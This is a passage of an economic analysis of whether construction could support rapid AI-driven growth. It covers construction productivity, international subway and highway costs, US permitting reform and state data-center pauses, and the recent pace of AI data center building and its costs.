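Measured productivity in industrial building rose too much in 2023 to be explained by crews working faster. Output rose 49.5% while hours rose 2.6%. The hours exclude subcontractors, who did about 85% of the work on industrial buildings in 2012. If the main contractors passed more work to subcontractors, or took on more expensive projects with the same staff, measured productivity would rise sharply even if no one built faster.

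The evidence from earlier years is more convincing. Between 2006 and 2016, productivity in industrial building grew more than 5% a year, with or without subcontractors counted, although it fell over the next two years. Large industrial projects therefore seem able to become more productive in a way that homebuilding has not.

Older price data could easily hide such a difference. Garcia and Molloy explain that before 1997, the official deflator for factories, offices and other nonresidential buildings was an average of the house-price index and one contractor's cost index. The 74% rise in the relative price of factories that Choi and Lee report for 1970 to 2020 may therefore partly reflect house prices.

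The argument about small firms applies only weakly to data centers and fabs, because their owners can hire the biggest contractors and reuse a design from one site to the next. Many can also choose open land, and Garcia and Molloy found faster productivity growth where a larger share of building took place away from city centers. Some of Potter's obstacles remain, since soil and utility connections still vary and fabs are far rarer than houses. Transport should matter less, because a truckload of prefabricated electrical equipment is worth much more than a truckload of bedroom walls.

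Highways are also large projects, yet their measured productivity has been falling, which suggests that size alone does not ensure productivity growth. Part of the measured decline may be due to an error in the deflator.

Productivity in industrial building grew a little over 5% a year from 2006 to 2016, but even that pace would not be enough for a takeoff with human crews. If productivity rose 5% a year throughout construction, the workforce would still have to grow about 24% a year for building output to grow 30%. Construction employs 5.2% of US payroll workers, so at that rate it would need all of them in about 14 years, compared with 11 years if productivity did not grow.

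## What subway costs in different countries show

Subways are easier to compare across countries than houses, which vary so much that it is hard to tell who builds them most efficiently. Cities around the world use the same kinds of tunnel-boring machines to dig similar tunnels, then fit them with similar tracks, signals and escalators. Yet a kilometer of subway can cost ten times as much in one rich city as in another, and differences in the ground are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

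### From Istanbul to New York

Researchers at New York University's Transit Costs Project have spent years collecting these costs. Their database covered 755 lines in 60 countries by February 2026, according to *What the data is telling us*. The lines total about 20,800 kilometers and cost an average of $252 million per kilometer in 2025 dollars.

*Construction costs of urban rail projects worldwide* (Levy, Goldwyn and colleagues, 2025) takes each line's cost from government documents, trade journals or news reports, and excludes the trains where possible. To make the costs comparable, it converts them to dollars at purchasing power parity, an exchange rate that allows for differences in price levels between countries, and then adds US inflation since the middle of the construction period. Milan's Line 4, for example, cost about €1.7 billion. At $1.30 to the euro, that is $2.2 billion, or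 $2.6 billion in 2023 dollars, which is $173 million for each of the line's 15.2 kilometers. The paper also records how much of each line is in tunnel, because tunnels cost far more than surface track.

These lines from the dataset run entirely underground.

| Line | Construction period | Cost per kilometer, 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul, M4 extension | 2015–2022 | $83 million |
| Seoul, Shinbundang Line, first phase | 2005–2011 | $149 million |
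| Milan, Line 4 | 2015–2024 | $173 million |
| Berlin, U5 extension | 2010–2020 | $399 million |
| London, Northern Line extension | 2015–2021 | $685 million |
| Singapore, Thomson Line | 2014–2024 | $783 million |
| Los Angeles, Purple Line, third section | 2020–2027 | $857 million |

The first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost far more than any of these. Streetsblog NYC's *Vision Zero Cities* (2025) puts it at $2.5 billion a mile, or about $1.55 billion a kilometer, roughly ten times the figure for Seoul. The exact ratio is uncertain. One source gives a higher total for the Seoul line, which would lower the ratio to about seven, while according to the Transit Costs Project's website, New York projects cost 20 times as much per kilometer as Seoul's.

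National averages vary almost as widely. *Understanding the Drivers of Transit Construction Costs in Canada* (Mok, Crane and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,085 subway, tram and other rail projects. The average cost per kilometer was $89 million in Chile, $95 million in Spain, $377 million in Canada and $949 million in Hong Kong. Some of this variation reflects how much each country tunnels, but a new surface tram line in Toronto costs $249 million a kilometer, more than Seoul's automated underground line. National income, union membership and the cost of living explain little of the variation. Since 1995, costs have stayed level or fallen in the cheapest countries and risen steeply in English-speaking ones.

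### How the Second Avenue Subway became so expensive

The first phase of the Second Avenue Subway added three stations in Manhattan. The Transit Costs Project estimates in its 2023 final report that this phase cost 8 to 12 times as much as a comparable line would in Italy, Sweden or Istanbul. The report divides the difference into five factors that multiply together.

| Cause | Factor | Cost of a line that should cost $100 million |
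|---|---|---|
| Oversized stations | 2.06 | $206 million |
| Custom-made systems and finishes | 1.35 | $278 million |
| Labor | 1.5 | $417 million |
| Procurement | 1.85 | $772 million |
| Outside design and management | 1.2 | $926 million |

The report's own total is a factor of 9.34, presumably because it multiplies unrounded figures. Much of the increase comes from compounding, since the line would cost $396 million if the five premiums were added instead of multiplied.

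Stations made up 77% of construction costs, and the report estimates that overbuilding tripled their cost. With stations of normal size, the total would have been 0.77/3 + 0.23, or 49% of the actual figure, which gives the factor of 2.06. At 72nd Street, crews dug out 400 meters for a platform 187 meters long. In France, Italy and Sweden, the excavation is typically 5% longer than the trains. New York filled the extra length with track crossovers, machine rooms, offices and changing areas for different groups of staff. Engineers also blamed a fire code that requires passengers to be able to leave within six minutes. They said this made a full-length mezzanine necessary, but Turkey builds stations without one under the same code.

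The systems factor covers escalators, ventilation, signals and station finishes. Each of the three stations had its own design, and the three used two escalator contractors between them, so the builders saved little by repeating work.

Labor accounts for about half of construction costs in New York and about a quarter in Sweden. If an item costs $25 in labor and $75 in everything else, labor has to rise to $75 to make up half the cost, which raises the total from $100 to $150. According to the report, higher pay explains at most a quarter of the difference, and overstaffing explains most of the rest. New York used 46 workers per shift to run and support its tunnel-boring machine, though interviewees thought 30 would be enough. That example implies about 50% too many workers, but the cost shares imply labor costs three times as high. The labor estimate therefore depends heavily on those shares,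 which industry insiders reported.

The procurement factor has the weakest evidence, which comes mostly from interviews, including one with a manager who thought bad procurement doubled costs. The mechanism is plausible, though. New York favors fixed-price contracts, which make the contractor pay for most surprises underground, so contractors bid higher. Few companies compete, and those that do add about 20% for red tape. Italy, Spain and Turkey publish standard prices for each item of work, so when a tunnel needs more concrete than planned, both sides already know what the extra concrete should cost.

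Outside firms' design and management contracts added 21% to construction costs on New York's Second Avenue Subway, compared with 7% or 8% on most French projects. Consultants can work well if someone at the agency knows enough to direct them. Boston's transit agency had only four to six full-time employees managing its Green Line Extension, the largest project in its history, and nobody stopped the consultants from studying tunnels that were obviously unworkable.

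If robots did all the construction work for free and nothing else changed, the $926 million line would still cost more than $450 million, over four times as much as the same line built in Sweden by well-paid human workers. The saving could be larger, because part of the procurement premium goes to paying crews while they wait during delays. AI could also give an agency with six employees the equivalent of a large engineering department. But contractors on Second Avenue complained that the power company missed agreed dates for switching off its cables, and better engineering advice would not have fixed that.

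Fixing one cause at a time may also be harder than the table suggests. In Pedestrian Observations' *Project Delivery and Overengineering are the Same Problem*, Levy, who worked on the report, now argues that oversized designs and bad procurement have closely linked causes. In London, both problems appeared together from the 1990s. Each central station on Crossrail, a cross-city rail line, required digging out 150,000 to 200,000 cubic meters, versus 85,000 for a Stockholm station serving trains only slightly shorter. Levy blames organizations that each add their own requirements without coordinating, which makes both designs and contracts more expensive. Overstaffing, by contrast, is mainly a problem in the northeastern United States, and California has very high costs without it.

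### A smaller gap outside New York

New York's costs are so high that they distort the American average. But even outside New York, US lines cost more than similar lines in Canada and Europe, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Five Takeaways From Eno's Transit Capital Construction Database*. They cost less per kilometer overall, at $107 million compared with $138 million, because American cities build mostly on the surface.

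| Share of the line in tunnel | United States, without New York | Canada and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 20% | $73 million per km | $52 million per km |
| More than 80% | $354 million per km | $215 million per km |

The Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, initially described the costs of surface lines in the United States and other countries as comparable overall. After adding more countries to its database, it estimated that American surface lines cost 48% more and tunnels 57% more, again excluding New York. These premiums are serious, but far smaller than the tenfold difference on Second Avenue.

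Costs also vary widely within countries. China has the cheapest project in the Transit Costs Project's database, yet the first phase of Shanghai's Line 20 costs $604 million a kilometer, close to British and Dutch levels. Oslo built one underground line for $110 million a kilometer and is spending $330 million a kilometer on another, partly because it is mining the stations out of rock instead of digging them from the street. In Yokohama, Japan, a short line through reclaimed land cost nearly $800 million a kilometer. Physical conditions affect costs, and the Eno Center cites favorable soil as one reason Chile's are low. It found no link between costs and a country's legal system or how centralized its government is.

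Construction times differ less between countries than prices do. The Eno Center found that mostly tunneled lines took an average of 90 months to build in the United States and 81 months in ten other countries, including low-cost builders such as South Korea, Italy and Chile. These averages leave out planning, where American projects may lose more time, and any project that took longer than 150 months. Even so, a country can build subways cheaply and still take almost seven years to finish one, so low prices would not be enough for a takeoff that might double output every year or two.

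### Why American highways became more expensive

American highways have also become much more expensive to build, which suggests that subways are not a special case. Brooks and Liscow (2023), in *Infrastructure Costs*, found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a new mile of Interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Their *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?* puts the cost at about $8.75 million a mile until 1969 and roughly $25 million by the 1980s, in 2016 dollars.

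To explain the increase, Brooks and Liscow point to what they call "citizen voice", changes in law and in the courts that gave residents more influence over public projects. Costs began to climb in the early 1970s, when this influence was growing. Broadstreet's *Infrastructure revolts* notes that newer highways also wind more, as they would if planners steered around people who objected. Wages and material prices barely rose over the period, so they can't explain the increase. It also didn't come from states building the easy roads first, since costs rose just as much after Brooks and Liscow allowed for terrain and other local geography.

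Brooks and Liscow call this evidence suggestive. Growing wealth is a rival explanation, since rising incomes and house prices account statistically for about half of the increase. Brookings' *How high are infrastructure costs?* reports that they accounted for nearly all of it in the 2019 version of the study. The two explanations may overlap, because richer residents can afford both lawyers and quieter roads. Some of the extra money therefore probably bought things people wanted, such as less noise and fewer demolished homes.

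In South Korea, by contrast, residents' objections rarely change a subway project much, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *South Korea*. Residents often file complaints about a new subway's route or vibrations, and these sometimes delay the work.

Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe found in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?* that spending per mile driven on American highways fell 10% between 1984 and 2008, even though the price of new lanes more than doubled. This can happen when more drivers share existing roads. An economy growing a few percent a year can rely on such spare capacity for decades, but one growing 30% a year would use it up much sooner.

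### Slow reform in high-cost cities

An optimist can take these gaps as proof that high costs come from institutions and could fall without any new technology. Milan, Istanbul and Sweden have all built subways for a fraction of New York's costs, despite difficulties of their own. Milan and Istanbul dig through ancient ruins, and Istanbul also has to plan for earthquakes. Sweden pays its tunnel miners about $90,000 a year, plus almost as much again in benefits. Companies that can choose where to build need only find a few places with good institutions, which is much easier than reforming every country.

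The history of reform is less encouraging. In the 1930s, New York's subways already cost about four times as much as those in London and Paris, Levy writes, and the premium over Paris has grown since. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, says lessons from the first phase of Second Avenue will save more than $1 billion on the second, according to Metro Magazine's *Second Avenue Subway Phase 2 Advances into Major Construction Stage* (2026). The second phase has a budget of $6.97 billion and is due to be finished in fall 2032, according to Metro Magazine's *New York MTA Advances Final Contract for Second Avenue Subway Expansion* (2026). A saving of $1 billion is about an eighth of what the project would otherwise have cost, while the Transit Costs Project thinks New York could save almost nine-tenths.

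Even that saving may not last. The MTA's next proposal, a line west along 125th Street, would cost $7.7 billion and have stations more than 100 feet underground. In *Digging Out of a Very Deep Hole*, the Effective Transit Alliance, an advocacy group, calculates that the line would be the most expensive subway in the world. Colon (2026) reports in *Shallower, Smaller Stations Could Cut 125th Street Subway Costs In Half* that changing the station design could halve the price. Levy finds that since the 2023 report, American designs have improved in places, but procurement has not improved at all and has often become worse.

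Cities can even abandon a cheaper way to build. Vancouver saved money on its Canada Line by digging a trench along the street and covering it over, but shop owners sued, and some cases lasted until 2020, 11 years after the line opened. The city chose a bored tunnel for its next subway.

Subway costs have fallen in Italy, so improvement is possible, but successful builders took decades to acquire their skills. A city-owned engineering firm has worked on Milan's metro since 1955, and Istanbul's contractors learned over 30 years as they built about 300 kilometers of track. If an economy doubled every two years, it would double ten times during a reform that took 20 years. Countries that already build well would therefore have a large advantage at the start of a takeoff, and high-cost countries would probably still have high construction costs when it ended.

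### How data centers differ from subways

Transit agencies have weaker reasons to control costs than the companies that build data centers. An agency has no competitor to take its passengers if it overbuilds a station, and politicians often promote transit projects as a source of jobs, which makes high spending part of the appeal. A company that is slow to finish a data center may lose customers to a rival.

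A subway has to go where the passengers are, but data centers can go on open land, which avoids most of the difficulties of working under a crowded city.

Data centers are also more repetitive than subways. An engineer in Los Angeles told the Transit Costs Project that American road projects are essentially commodities. A new parking garage, for instance, is one of thousands, so builders know the costs and risks, and a public agency can safely leave the planning to consultants. A subway combines tunnels, tracks, signals and trains, and the United States has built only dozens of urban rail lines in a generation. The shell of a data center is more like the garage. Chip fabs are more like the subway, and they also cost more in some countries than in others.

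The power lines that data centers need are more like subways and highways than the data centers themselves are. A long transmission line has to cross land with many owners, and a regulated utility with no direct competitor usually controls the line. A data center's owner can avoid a hostile town by moving to another site, but the power line to that site may still have to pass through several others.

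## Permits, local opposition and lawsuits

A long power line may need approval from towns, a state and several federal agencies, and its opponents can then sue. Robots wouldn't shorten this process, most of which takes place before construction starts. How much it would slow a takeoff depends on whether governments can handle many more projects at once, and on whether developers can build elsewhere when one government refuses.

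### How a project gets permission

Zoning usually comes first. A town or county decides what people may build on each piece of land, and a developer whose plans don't fit has to ask for a rezoning or a special permit. The request usually goes through public hearings and often a vote by local politicians, so neighbors have the most influence at this stage.

State agencies issue permits for things like water use and air pollution, including exhaust from a data center's backup generators. Some states also require their own environmental review. California's review law gives opponents grounds to sue that federal reform can't remove, according to the Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*.

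The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. It applies to a private project only when the project needs something from a federal agency, such as money, land or a permit to fill in wetlands. A data center on private land may need none of these and so avoid NEPA, but a transmission line across a national forest can't avoid it because it uses federal land.

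The depth of the review depends on the likely harm. For types of project that normally do little damage, an agency can use a *categorical exclusion*, which takes little paperwork. According to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, the agency generally prepares an *environmental assessment* if it expects no significant effects or doesn't know whether there will be any. Projects with significant effects need a full *environmental impact statement*. The agency announces that it will write one, publishes a draft for public comment, issues a final version and then makes its decision. The review itself doesn't grant permission, and the developer may still need permits under other laws, such as the Clean Water Act.

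Opponents can sue over any of these approvals. In a NEPA case, the court decides whether the agency studied the project's effects properly, not whether the project is a good idea. Until December 2026, opponents had up to six years to sue, and a judge who found the study inadequate could cancel the approval and halt construction while the agency redid the study.

### Federal reviews have become faster

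The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) has the best figures on full impact statements. The council, a White House office that oversees NEPA, analyzed 1,903 statements that agencies completed over those 15 years.

| Year of final statement | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time, years | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
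| Share finished within two years | 24% | 30% | 39% | 41% | 33% | 41% |

These times run from the agency's announcement to the final statement, so they exclude earlier preparation but include pauses, even those the developer asked for. The decision typically takes another 2.8 months. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for impact statements, but this can explain only part of the improvement, since agencies had begun many of the recent statements before then.

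The White House uses a much higher figure, an average of 4.5 years to review an energy project, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). That figure may reflect older data, since the council's average time from announcement to decision was 4.5 years for 2010 to 2018 and 3.8 years for 2021 to 2024. Averages are also well above medians because a few reviews take far longer than the rest. Agencies finished 542 of the statements within two years, but 15 took 13 to 14 years.

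Full environmental impact statements make up only about 1% of NEPA reviews, and the rest are much quicker. Environmental assessments at the Department of Transportation, for example, took an average of 9.6 months. The Center for Progressive Reform, which is skeptical of permitting reform, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. That may be true of federal decisions as a whole, but the projects that need full statements include many of the largest and most disruptive ones, and a takeoff would require unusually many of them.

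### What lawsuits add

The research institute Resources for the Future found in July 2025 that opponents had sued over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that completed full impact statements. Joule Post reports that the challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, while the rest took 38. The 15-month difference may overstate the effect of the lawsuits, since people are more likely to sue over projects that were already in difficulty. It may also understate the effect, because projects cancelled because of lawsuits never reach operation and so are left out of the comparison.

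The Breakthrough Institute, another research group, found a much longer delay in its study of 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Litigation delayed energy projects by an average of 3.9 years. Agencies won 71% of those cases, so opponents could often hold up a project for years and still lose. Disputes that reach an appeals court are among the longest, though, so the typical lawsuit probably causes a shorter delay.

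### Courts and presidents narrow the reviews

In May 2025, the Supreme Court told lower courts in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* to defer to agencies about what belongs in an environmental impact statement. It also held that an agency needn't study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review. An agency deciding whether a data center can fill in a wetland may therefore be able to ignore emissions from a separate power plant that will supply the data center. The case was the Court's first in two decades on the scope of these reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*.

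Two months later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to speed up permits for data centers. The law firm Williams Mullen explains that it covers large or strategically important data centers and much of their supply chain and energy equipment. Agencies must identify or create categorical exclusions that these projects can use. According to Power Magazine, the order also directs the Army Corps of Engineers to develop a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers, so that one set of conditions could cover many similar sites. Qualifying projects can join a federal program called FAST-41, which publishes their permitting schedules. Arnold & Porter's *Data Centers and Permitting Reform* (2025) notes that the program also gave opponents two years to sue instead of six.

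Accepting a federal subsidy can trigger an environmental review under NEPA even if a factory needs no federal permit, so in October 2024 Congress exempted many of the chip factories it was subsidizing.

The rules for writing environmental reviews have also changed. In January 2026, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) completed the repeal of the government-wide regulations. Agencies now rely on their own procedures, which they will soon have to rewrite again.

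### The December 2026 permitting law

That rewriting follows from the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176. Agencies have until June 2027 to update their procedures, but the main changes to NEPA lawsuits took effect immediately. Joule Post describes those changes as follows.

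| | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| If the court finds a flaw | It could cancel the approval or halt construction | The agency corrects the review, and the project can continue |
| Who can sue | Anyone claiming injury | People who allege direct harm and raised the issue during public comment |
| State refusal to certify that a project meets water standards | Broad grounds | Clear and convincing evidence |

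The shorter deadline probably matters less than the change in what courts can do. Even Bookbinder (2026), a fierce critic of the bill, wrote in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* that 150 days was "more than enough time" for anyone who had followed the review, because plaintiffs already try to sue quickly. But if a lawsuit can no longer stop construction, opponents have much less to gain from filing a weak one. Bookbinder thought the October version of the bill would effectively repeal NEPA by reducing the number of reviews and making the remaining ones unenforceable.

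The law also makes it harder for the government to revoke permits and expands federal authority over the routes of some interstate power lines, according to *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026). Oil companies, renewable energy developers and many unions supported the law, while many environmental groups and several tribal groups opposed it.

The law removes delays for data centers but also adds a cost. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) reports that they will have to pay for their own grid connections. Energy Secretary Chris Wright went further, saying that a new data center would have to develop its own power supply.

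BAAJA goes beyond earlier proposals. The SPEED Act, which passed the House, also limited NEPA lawsuits and required agencies to conduct reviews at the same time instead of one after another, according to the California State Association of Counties' *Federal Update*. Congress.wiki's *Protect American AI Act of 2026* summarizes a separate House bill from March 2026 that would have stopped courts from canceling permits for data centers and their infrastructure. BAAJA applies a similar rule to NEPA cases about any kind of project.

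Some Democrats wanted to wait and write their own version after taking control of Congress in January. The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, is already calling for changes (Groetzinger 2026, *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*). But Trump would have to sign any amendment, or Congress would have to override his veto, so the main provisions will probably last for at least two years.

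These reforms don't replace local zoning or most state permits. The Institute for Progress, which supports limits on courts' powers in NEPA cases, warns that such limits also leave agencies short of staff. The reforms should help power lines, pipelines and plants on federal land the most. A data center that needs no federal approval gains little directly, although it may get electricity sooner.

### New York and Texas pause new data centers

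Some states tightened their rules while the federal government was loosening its own. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 stops the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. She said the state needed time to write rules that protect the environment and electricity customers (King, 2026, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*).

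The order sets no fixed end date for the pause, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), although Hochul described it as lasting about a year. It will last until another state agency finishes studying data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities, so a delay in the study would extend the pause.

The order has large gaps. It doesn't affect projects whose applications the state had already accepted as complete, and local governments can keep issuing their own permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt. In June, the legislature had passed a stricter bill with a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State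 enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

New York paused data center permits after a rush of proposals. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, and more than 8 of those had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The total is almost twice the data center capacity that was under construction in the United States at the end of 2024. Many of the requests were probably speculative, so the pause will hold back far less than 12 gigawatts of actual construction.

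Any tally of projects blocked by local opposition can overstate what was lost. A developer may propose the same data center in three counties and build it in the one that agrees. The tally would then count two lost data centers, when the real loss was some time and legal fees. Delays are even harder to add up, because a project's full value doesn't show whether it was delayed by a month or three years.

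Lawmakers in 14 other states have introduced similar restrictions, according to *The Affordability Crisis Is Coming for AI* (2026), an essay from FEE, a free-market think tank that opposes them. Most state bills never pass. Even in Texas, which has a reputation for welcoming industry, Governor Greg Abbott temporarily halted approvals of new data centers in August, according to Thompson's *The next data center bottleneck isn't power. It's public support* (2026). Thompson, who recruits executives for the industry, considers lack of public support a growing obstacle alongside the shortage of power.

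### Long waits and limited capacity

A two-year review does not necessarily reduce the number of projects that open each year. A developer can send ten projects through review at once, and can do design work and order equipment while it waits. Even during New York's year-long pause, a developer can work on getting local approval.

Fast growth would require developers to plan further ahead. Suppose every project needs a review lasting 2.2 years, the 2024 median. If construction grows 30% a year, developers have to apply for about 1.8 times as much building as they are starting now (1.3^2.2 ≈ 1.8), and if it doubles every year, 4.6 times as much. Companies could afford this because applications cost little compared with buildings, but some plans would be out of date before the permits arrived.

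Delays are more expensive once construction has started. In its example of a 500-megawatt solar plant, Joule Post treats the full cost of about $845 million as committed and earning nothing during the extra 15 months that challenged projects take. But a developer still waiting for permission has normally spent only a small part of the total. If a court stops work on a half-built plant, hundreds of millions of dollars do sit idle. BAAJA removes this more expensive kind of delay by letting construction continue during a NEPA dispute.

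A fixed capacity to review projects would be much worse for growth than a long wait. Federal agencies completed about 127 full impact statements a year between 2010 and 2024. If that were the most they could complete, and the number of projects needing one rose 30% a year, after five years they would have a backlog of nearly seven years' work, and it would keep growing. Applying earlier wouldn't help, because each new application would add to the backlog.

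The true limit is higher than 127, because agencies could hire more people if Congress paid for them. They can also avoid individual reviews by creating a categorical exclusion or nationwide permit, which can then cover any number of similar projects. This works much better for data centers and solar farms, which companies build to standard designs, than for new dams or mines.

AI could raise capacity further by drafting studies and checking applications, but Binder goes too far in assuming, for the growth estimates, that it eliminates regulatory delays altogether. Opponents could use the same AI to write thousands of detailed objections, which officials would have to consider. A town council also can't hold a hundred times as many public hearings, even if the paperwork is ready. If elected officials insist on deciding each large project themselves, their time becomes one of the weak links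 in Jones and Tonetti's model.

### Would building move to more permissive places?

Binder expects construction to move elsewhere if one government blocks it, and the potential gains give governments a strong reason to compete for it. If one region's economy grew 30% a year and another's grew 3%, the first would more than triple in size relative to the second in five years. Its government would have far more tax revenue to spend and, if the regions were rival countries, could also have a larger army. On this view, most places could refuse new factories and data centers without stopping a takeoff, as long as a few large ones accepted them.

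Loudoun County in Virginia already receives gains like these on a small scale. Data centers occupy about 4% of its commercial parcels but provide 38% of its general-fund revenue, according to FEE. That money has helped the county lower its property tax rate to the lowest in Northern Virginia.

Singapore provides some evidence that developers move. After it stopped approving new data centers in 2019, companies built many just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. They could still serve customers in Singapore, so they gave up little by moving. New York's pause is less than five months old, so it is too early to tell whether developers will take their projects elsewhere.

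Mines, power lines and factories would be harder to move than data centers. A data center needs land, power, chips and a network connection, and many places can offer the land. A mine has to be where the ore is, a power line has to connect particular places, and a factory depends on nearby suppliers and skilled workers. In Binder's model, hundreds of industries expand together, so a small country with permissive rules would have to import most of its machinery at first. Its growth would then depend on how fast factories could expand in countries with stricter rules.

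Governments can also stop companies from moving abroad. The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, so it can influence which countries host the largest AI data centers. A country that approved projects in a week would gain little if it couldn't get the chips. These controls don't prevent developers from moving between American states, where competition for projects should work best.

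A welcoming state may not stay welcoming as construction increases. New York's pause followed a surge in proposals, and the Texas pause came despite the state's reputation for easy approval. In a Gallup poll that FEE cites, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data center in their area. If opposition depends on how much construction people see nearby, developers who concentrate in the most permissive places will make those places less permissive. Two pauses are too few to establish such a pattern, and both are meant to be temporary.

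Money might reduce some of the opposition. Water and energy use were the leading concerns in the Gallup poll, and 15% of respondents mentioned higher utility bills. FEE cites an Electric Power Research Institute estimate that data center growth slightly reduced average electricity prices between 2015 and 2024 by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more customers. That period mostly predates the current boom, but BAAJA's rule that data centers pay for grid upgrades also addresses the concern about bills. In an economy growing 30% a year, developers could also pay residents far more than they do now. Payments would be less persuasive to people who object to AI itself, such as the protesters who gathered in New York in September to demand a freeze on it.

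National governments could also overrule local ones instead of waiting for companies to move. BAAJA does this to a limited extent with interstate power lines and state water certifications. A government that feared falling behind a rival could go much further and take over zoning for data centers and factories, but this might turn local opposition into a national political fight.

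## How fast data centers and their power supply are being built

AI companies are already adding computing power far faster than 30% a year, and the chips need buildings and electricity. The construction boom since 2024 is the closest thing yet to a test of how quickly builders can meet demand from AI, although people still do almost all the on-site work.

The research group Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. The record for power capacity, which is closer to what builders have to supply, has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity has grown faster mostly because newer chips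 do more computing with the same electricity.

In September 2026 the largest operating AI data center was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts of *IT power*, the electrical capacity for its computing hardware alone. By November, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI often infers these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top two could be wrong. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. At that pace, the capacity of the largest site would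 double in about 16 months, slower than the recent trend, but a company that hasn't broken ground yet could still build a larger site by mid-2028.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, around 80% more than the roughly $410 billion Tom's Hardware reports for them in 2025. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists plans of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. In June, Epoch AI calculated that these four companies and Oracle would soon be investing more cash than their operations bring in.

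### Colossus 2, from cleared land to 946 megawatts

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows the site through satellite images, drone photographs and company filings.

| Date | Progress | IT power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Crews start clearing land beside an existing building | 0 | – |
| September 8, 2025 | Batteries and 121 chillers are in place, gas turbines not fully connected | 0 | – |
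| October 19, 2025 | First group of chips running | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 6, 2026 | Second group running | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 15, 2026 | Third group running | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (forecast) | Third building complete | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

xAI had the first chips running at its data center less than eight months after land clearing began, and the site reached 946 megawatts in 15 and a half months. An existing building gave the company a head start.

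Even Colossus 2 took longer than forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that it would reach one gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in February 2026, after 12 months of construction. With Epoch AI's usual allowance of 40% for cooling and other overheads, the site had about 690 megawatts in early April and 1,320 in mid-June, so it reached one gigawatt one to four months late. Epoch AI expected the other sites it tracked in 2025 to need up to 3.6 years of construction to reach one gigawatt.

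These times start when land clearing becomes visible from above, so they leave out the search for a site, the permits and the first equipment orders. In some cases, it takes more than four years from buying land to opening a data center, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### What a gigawatt costs

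The broker Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs about $35 billion (Investing.com, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, 2025). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, puts the cost at $50–60 billion. The table uses Bernstein's numbers, and the rows marked "about" are calculated from its totals.

| Part | Share of total | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
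| AI chips | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| Other computing hardware | about 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Turbines and generators | 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Transformers | 5% | $1.8 billion |
| Backup power supplies | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Other electrical and mechanical systems | about 14% | $4.9 billion |
| Building, land and other site costs | about 9% | $3.2 billion |

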